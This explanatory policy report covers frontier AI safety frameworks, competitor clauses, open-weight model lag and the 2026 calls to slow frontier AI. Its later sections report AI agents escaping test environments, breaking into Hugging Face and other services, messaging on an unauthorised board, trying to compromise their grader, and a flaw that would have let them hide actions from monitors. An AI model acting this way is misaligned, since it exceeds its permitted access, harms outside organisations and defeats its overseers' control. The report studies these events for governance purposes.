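*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 12 companies that had published a policy by December 2025. Twenty companies made the Seoul commitments, and the eight missing from the list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developers 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. The 20 include the first seven White House signatories, six of which had published a policy, compared with six of the other 13. All six of the early signatories'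 policies set conditions for halting deployment, but only three of the other six did.

Publishing a safety policy is no longer entirely voluntary. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the EU code of practice calls for its signatories to define levels of risk.

### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. Companies received no credit for work they kept private, so their scores may differ from their actual compliance.

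The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI the highest at 83.3% and Apple the lowest at 13.3%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have kept quiet about their security measures because publishing them can help thieves. But the companies also averaged only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, a practice that works better when people know about it.

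The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because many companies earned full marks only because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies have a commercial incentive to do so anyway, and Downs and colleagues consider this kind of compliance weak evidence of a strong norm. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing information with the government.

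| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| All other signatories | 10 | 40.7% |

### Why later signatories scored lower

As the group grew from seven companies to 15 and then 16, its average score fell from 69% to 56% and then 53%. Because all the scores come from the same date, they don't show whether growth made any company less careful, and the newcomers may have been less careful from the start. To detect an effect of growth, researchers would need to score the first seven companies before and after the others joined. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the early signatories' existing business practices.

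Resources could also explain the gap. The six highest scorers were the seven original signatories except Inflection, and all six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. This makes it hard to separate the effect of joining early from that of being a leading developer. Inflection joined early but was small, and its score of only 36.7% suggests that resources mattered more than when a company joined. However, Apple came last despite being richer than almost all the others.

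Another possibility is that the promises did not fit some of the newcomers. Wang and colleagues note that a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly doesn't develop models. Salesforce and Palantir, for example, mainly sell software that uses other companies' models.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, graded eight developers on a wider range of safety practices. Some of these developers never signed the White House commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI received C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu all received grades in the D range. Meta and Alibaba are much larger than Anthropic, so size alone cannot explain these grades. A developer's priorities seem to matter too, and more developers bring a wider range of priorities.

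### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

A careless newcomer can also affect how more careful developers behave. Several of them have safety policies with a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax a safeguard if rivals do not apply it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has the most detailed conditions. If a rival develops or releases a model that reaches OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.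 The clause may change, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has been rewriting the framework.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer and did not attach conditions like OpenAI's. The company recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

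Meta's policy takes rivals into account earlier, when deciding whether a model crosses a risk threshold. Its thresholds depend on whether the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already provides the same help, Meta could conclude that its own model does not cross the threshold, so it would have no safeguard to relax and no change to announce. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use baselines that stay the same when a rival releases a new model. OpenAI measures a model's help with known biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI.

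### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and has since widened its competitor clause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version introduced the broader clause that Mengesha describes, which let Anthropic lower a safeguard even if a rival was only about to pass a threshold without that safeguard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

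In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues more fully that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do, much as a company in Askell and colleagues' game defects when it has too little confidence that the other will cooperate.

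Like the American reinterpretation of the missile guidelines, the change was public and left current practice largely intact. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. But it now only recommends that the industry as a whole protect model weights from theft by the most capable states.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and lower them if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is common because companies publish little about their security. OpenAI must keep its safeguards if it cannot confirm that a rival lacks them, but Anthropic has to delay a model to match its rivals' safeguards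 only if it has strong evidence that those safeguards are good.

This promise to match rivals applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It requires strong evidence about every competitor that has such a model or soon will, so it becomes harder to trigger as capability spreads. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all of them do is 64% with two competitors and 13% with nine. Anthropic also promises to delay development or deployment as needed for safety when it has a significant lead, but it is less likely to have one as more developers approach the frontier.

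Anthropic also promises that if even one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Having more competitors could make this promise more likely to apply. If each independently has a 10% chance of introducing such a safeguard, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two competitors and 61% with nine.

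Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by pointing out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to abandon key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. He accepted that the company was responsible for making those commitments seem stronger than they were. A critic commented there that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot.

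Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They value the company's new public risk reports, but worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open. Constantin connects OpenAI's rewrite with a security breach and the growing abilities of OpenAI's own model, Astra, so it is not clear evidence that this is happening.

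### How one relaxation could lead to others

Suppose a newcomer releases a model without safeguards, and four established developers have competitor clauses with different triggers. Developer A relaxes its safeguards if one rival lacks them, B if two do, C if three do and D if four do. The newcomer's release leads A to relax, which leads B to relax, and so on until no developer has full safeguards. If A kept its safeguards, B, C and D would too. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will be willing to take each step in a chain like this.

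The table adds invented risks to this example. A developer with full safeguards has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and one without them has a 10% chance. The developers' risks are independent.

| Developers without full safeguards | Chance of at least one disaster | Added by the latest to relax, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | – |
| Newcomer | 13.5% | 8.6 |
| Newcomer and A | 21.4% | 7.9 |
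| Newcomer, A and B | 28.6% | 7.1 |
| Newcomer, A, B and C | 35.0% | 6.5 |
| All five | 41.0% | 5.9 |

OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk would stop the chain if the developers applied it strictly. But suppose each of them tolerates an increase of up to 8 points. A, B, C and D can then all relax, raising the risk by about 27 points in total. Each passes the test more easily than the developer before it because the risk is already higher. If they had to count every relaxation since the newcomer's release, A could still relax but B could not, because together they would add 15 points. A fixed starting point, like OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological weapons, would therefore make the test much stronger.

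A requirement to keep safeguards above the rival's level does not prevent successive reductions either. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, with the four established developers at 80 and the newcomer at 20. All four could drop to 21 and still be above the newcomer. If the newcomer then dropped to 10, they could drop to 11. A fixed minimum, such as Anthropic's promise to keep its existing protections, would not fall however careless the newcomer became.

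Public notice lets customers and governments object to a change and hold the developer to its stated reasons. But every other developer with a competitor clause also learns that another rival has lowered its safeguards, so notice may speed up a chain of relaxations unless something else limits it. A short delay between the announcement and the change would help, because the developer could correct a mistake before others copied it.

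Requiring proof of the rival's conduct prevents developers from relaxing their safeguards because of a rumour. Anthropic's earlier clause was weaker in this respect, since it applied even when a rival was only about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Two developers with that clause could each have lowered their safeguards because they expected the other to do so, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted.

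### Judging a release by the risk it adds

Competitor clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other models already pose. It makes sense to consider marginal risk because, once a rival has published the weights of a dangerous model, another developer's refusals protect few people and may turn away researchers with legitimate questions. Very strict safeguards can also do harm if they drive customers to a less careful service, just as American refusals to sell armed drones may have driven buyers to less careful sellers.

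This reasoning works only if the rival's model is a close substitute and will remain available. A developer can still add safeguards to a model it hosts on its own servers, unlike one whose weights it has published. If a competitor has relaxed its own safeguards in response to a hosted model, a temporary danger may become a lasting one. OpenAI's clause does not explicitly distinguish between hosted models and published weights. It can even apply when a rival has developed a dangerous model but not released it, although OpenAI would still have to show that relaxing its own safeguards added no meaningful risk.

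*Marginal risk is BS* rejects safety commitments that depend on rivals' conduct. It compares AI developers to laboratories that work with dangerous viruses. If one laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its work does not become acceptable because another laboratory is just as careless. The essay also argues that developers can make any increase in risk look acceptable by taking smaller steps. If 10 companies each add 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month, even though no single company's share looks alarming.

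The essay originally estimated that, with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk would be a third to a tenth of the total. A commenter showed that the marginal risk could be far smaller. In his example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 10% chance of being safe. The risk of disaster is 72% with one developer and 86.4% with two. A third raises it to 89.28%, only 2.88 percentage points more. The essay's author accepted the correction, which strengthens the objection. As in the earlier example with a 5% chance of defection, each developer in a larger group can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total risk rises.

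Two developers can each cite the other's release to justify their own. Suppose they release equally dangerous models at the same time, and either model alone would do all the damage. Neither release adds any risk given the other, but the harm would not happen if both developers held back. Considering each release separately misses the benefit of agreeing to wait.

Anthropic's current policy requires more explanation when the company relies on marginal risk. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to rivals, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These rules make it harder to use the argument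 quietly, but Anthropic still estimates the marginal risk itself. Williams and Freund warn that a developer that needs a small marginal risk to justify a release has an incentive to find one.

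## Open-weight models and developers close behind the frontier

A developer can defend a release by pointing to a rival's model only if that model is comparable. How soon a comparable model appears depends on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was six months if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than that of the earlier frontier model. An earlier estimate,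 covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

These figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

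The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model for *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The table shows CAISI's results with those of AISI and Epoch AI, including a later estimate of cyber ability from Epoch's *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | Open-weight models tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available each day, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
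| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The estimates use different tests, so the last row does not show that the lag has grown since the summer. A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

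The lag also does not measure how many people can run a model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. But Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

### How many developers are near the frontier

Epoch's scores also give a rough count of the developers near the frontier. In May 2026 OpenAI had the highest score, about 159. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were within 5 points of it, Moonshot was within 8, and Alibaba and Z.ai were within 10. That puts at least four, five or seven developers near the frontier, depending on the cutoff. For comparison, about 8 points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which came out eight months later. The scores are uncertain by several points.

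Such a count may overstate how independent the developers are. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from American models, or training it on their outputs. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If followers do train their models this way, a leader that slows down will also slow its followers.

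The count also leaves out everyone who can modify a published model, and some of them later become developers themselves. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories built on Meta's open-weight Llama model before China developed leading models of its own.

### Why cheaper training helps leaders and followers

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this. The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each actor can reach a higher level on the same budget, so the biggest spenders still tend to reach new capabilities first.

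Suppose a leader spends $400 million on each model, a follower spends $100 million, and a dollar buys twice as much effective computing power each year. After two years the follower can build what the leader can build now, but by then the leader has four times as much effective computing power as before. In general,

lag in years = log(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency).

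If the leader keeps a fourfold advantage, the lag falls from two years to one when efficiency quadruples each year instead of doubling. The formula assumes that the leader and the follower benefit from new methods at the same time, so secrecy would lengthen the lag and distillation would shorten it.

The leader's safety tests are therefore the most likely to give early warning of a dangerous new capability, but the followers' decisions determine how long any restriction on it lasts. If the leader refuses to publish a dangerous model and a follower publishes its equivalent six months later, the leader's refusal has delayed public access by six months.

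### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls it the first really capable open reasoning model, and notes that it appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. By comparison, open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

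DeepSeek's original technical report on R1 mostly covered training methods and performance. The version published in *Nature* eight months later included a fuller safety evaluation. In the same month, CAISI reported that an updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models tested.

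Some governments penalised DeepSeek, mainly by restricting its app. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked the app or banned it from government devices because of how it handled data. These restrictions could not affect copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

### Safety testing of the 2026 releases

Z.ai made the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, but when it released GLM-5.2 it reported no benchmark results for safeguards, cyber ability or resistance to hijacking. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used a jailbreak, but none of 10 tasks that involved developing a working attack without a stated malicious purpose. The model answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones. CAISI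 describes its results as a lower bound on the ease of misuse, since users can remove an open-weight model's refusals.

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own servers from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model before the weights were released and published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. It completed the simulated network attack in one of 10 attempts, compared with six or seven for the most capable closed models. Moonshot then released the weights with a technical report and a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

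Z.ai was more cautious in August with GLM-5.3. It wrote in the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber ability had grown faster than it expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards, gave selected security partners early access, and acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after release. The delay gave some defenders time to prepare, but the model could still carry out attacks. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

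These releases had more safety documentation than most. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The companies may have run tests that they kept private.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments through an industry association in December 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed soon afterwards that concern about the risks of Chinese models had grown as the models advanced. A year later, none of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had published the policy they had promised.

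Developers changed their practice more visibly in late 2026. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without weights. These changes followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The proposal dates from 16 October and is not yet in force, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The companies may have acted because they expected a penalty, but they also had reason to worry after hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

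It is not easy to verify that dangerous abilities have been removed from a model. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data from a model's training, but the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. It is also unclear how strict the Chinese government will be. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

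DeepSeek published its own policy in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will test models intended for open release without the safeguards of its hosted service, since later users won't have them. It then puts each model in one of three tiers for each risk:

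- L1 models are less capable than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish their weights after ordinary safety tests.
- L2 models match or exceed the best open-weight model but fall short of the closed frontier. They need further analysis, safeguards and approval.
- L3 models match or exceed the frontier. DeepSeek will withhold the weights unless it documents a sufficient margin of safety below its red lines.

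DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve the release of L2 and L3 weights. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, writes that the committee's members come from DeepSeek's own teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu adds that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

Like a competitor clause, the tiers depend on what rivals do. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 for cyber ability and the best closed model scores 70. A DeepSeek model that scores 60 would be in L2. If another developer then published the weights of a model that scores 65, the DeepSeek model would move to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval, although it would be as dangerous as before. Progress by closed developers can likewise move a model from L3 to L2. The red lines could set a fixed limit, but Actualno reports that they rest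 mainly on expert judgement.

### Did closed developers change their practices?

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded publicly that the company would bring some releases forward. Soon afterwards he said it needed a different approach to open source. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, after training a version to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber misuse to learn what a malicious user might achieve. Competition from DeepSeek may have encouraged faster releases, but a more demanding kind of safety test also followed it.

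R1 may also have led OpenAI to relax its safety policy, but this is less certain. The company published its competitor clause three months after R1, but the timing is the main evidence, and other rivals could also have prompted the clause. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 in August 2026 by warning others about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills. His warning does not show that OpenAI changed its own safeguards.

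Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. Qian objects in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody has specified how large a lead would be enough. She writes that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet many Americans still fear that China is about to overtake the US. If she is right, developers' willingness to hold back may depend more on how large they think the lead is than on the measured lead.

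### Why published weights change the decision

A developer can't undo mistakes after publishing a model's weights, so testing before release is more valuable. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability that another month of testing would reveal. The delay would forgo 2 units of benefit, and a dangerous model would cause 2 units of harm a month.

If the developer hosts the model, it might discover the problem after three months and withdraw the service. Skipping the test then causes 0.6 units of expected harm (10% of 6), so the test is not worth the delay. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers might be able to use the copies for two years. The expected harm is then 4.8 units (10% of 48), and the test is well worth the delay. But a developer that bears 1% of the harm counts only 0.048 of those 4.8 units, so without a penalty it would skip the test in both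 cases.

A government with authority over the publisher of a major model can easily identify and penalise it, and the threat of penalties can deter it. Penalties will rarely reach the users who do the damage, because people can later remove the safeguards in private on their own computers. Licences have the same weakness, since someone planning a crime is unlikely to worry about breaching a contract.

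### The case for publishing weights

Published weights let outsiders examine a model without its developer's cooperation. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, and AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. Developers could give vetted researchers similar access without publishing the weights, but they would choose who received it and could later withdraw it.

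Open-weight models also help defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models. American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. A possible compromise, suggested by Z.ai's early access programme, is to give defenders a model before everyone else.

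A third argument for open-weight models is that they limit the power of leading developers. If only a few companies control the best models, they can set prices, refuse customers and change a model that others rely on. An open-weight model gives users an alternative that nobody can withdraw. It can also be much cheaper, for attackers as well as for other users. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for comparable closed models.

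### Preventing spread or preparing for it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states should keep AI that could help make weapons away from terrorists, much as they try to do with fissile material. It proposes tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into AI services. It also argues that publishing the weights of such a model would be irreversible proliferation.

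Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, rejects this approach in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Because of the access effect, the number of people able to build a given capability keeps growing, so containing it would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and their users. She would instead have governments and companies strengthen their defences, for example by fixing vulnerable software, during what she calls the adaptation buffer. This is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

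The best reply from those who favour prevention is that the buffer is too short. If a hospital needs a year to replace vulnerable software and open-weight models catch up in six months, the hospital will be exposed for the other six. Withholding weights for another six months would close that gap, so even temporary prevention would help. Many biological defences would take longer than a year to put in place.

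Toner's side can answer that such a delay is a weakest-link good, because it fails if any one capable developer refuses to wait. Seven developers are within 10 points of the frontier and others are likely to join them, so no government can count on all of them to wait. Better defences would still work if one didn't, and would also help against stolen weights.

The evidence on cyber ability supports Toner's position more than permanent containment, because open-weight models have repeatedly caught up within months and defenders can use the same models to find flaws. Developers may still have reason to delay releasing weights. The case for withholding them would be stronger for a dangerous biological model, because a six-month buffer helps little against a threat that takes years to defend against.

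## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI and the White House accord

Withholding one model's weights is a limited form of restraint. In the second half of 2026, the leading American developers discussed going further and slowing the development of all their most capable models. There were only a few such developers, and three had recently discovered that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had escaped from test environments. But Chinese rivals were only months behind them.

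### The employees' letter

In July, employees of frontier developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people had signed by the end of the month. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that developers might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance too fast for people to understand or control. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

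The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. They did not promise to slow down or ask their employers to do so. The modest request probably made the letter easier to sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. The letter did not bind any of the companies, but it could ease the mutual doubt in Askell and colleagues' game because it showed each company that senior people at its rivals shared its worries.

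### The escaped agents

The letter appeared soon after the most serious of the breaches. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July during an evaluation of hacking ability. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

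Other developers then reported incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta had disclosed an incident. OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions.

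An agent that escapes during testing hurts the developer more directly than misuse by a customer does. The developer's own network is the first thing the agent can damage, and no customer shares the blame. The developer's share of the harm in the inequality at the start is therefore larger, which gives the developer more reason to be careful whatever its rivals do.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

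Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold too, and later said that run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI also stopped many tasks involving its unreleased model Astra, because it had concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking ability, the level at which its own safety policy required a pause. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

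Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but Anthropic had its own reason to stop because its models had also broken into other organisations' systems. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that one company's restraint led to the other's.

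OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. No rival is publicly known to have stopped training in response.

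OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do, and this use continues after the pauses. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a frontier developer.

Public tests could hardly have detected a delay in OpenAI's progress. Its models have gained about a point a month on Epoch AI's index, so two weeks without progress would leave them half a point behind where they would otherwise be, much less than the uncertainty in the scores. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it slowed work on the model. A company that stops alone for two weeks might not do so for six months, because the delay would then be long enough for customers to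 notice.

### Amodei's plan and his rivals' endorsements

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Seven months earlier, his company had dropped its pledge not to develop dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wanted a slowdown now because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because, he argued, the Hugging Face breach showed how badly containment could fail. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months, stronger agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

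Amodei proposed that outside evaluators first work inside each company, with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. For example, they might agree that a model able to attack software on its own must pass specified safety checks before they develop it further. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

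The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* sets out Amodei's four levels of international agreement, in order of difficulty. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, or require tests before release. They could also set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, or slow AI development as a whole.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, endorsed the essay within an hour. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis followed the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse the call.

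None of these endorsements included a number. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody can observe how fast a company would otherwise have progressed, so a rival could not tell whether he was keeping his word.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, makes a related objection, that compliance with the speed limit would be hard to verify. Amodei compared the limit to Cold War limits on missiles, but satellites can count missiles, while a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance.

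Evaluators inside the companies could see more. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. Evaluators would have to report how fast a company is advancing, as well as how safely it works, to give rivals the early warning that Fudenberg and Koh hoped for.

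### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also argues that the American lead over Chinese developers limits any slowdown. If he is right, that much time may not be available.

If American developers are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the two are level after 12 months. The Americans would have reached that point in six months at full speed, so slowing down has gained them six months, exactly the length of their lead. They would gain the same six months by the time the two are level at any other reduced speed.

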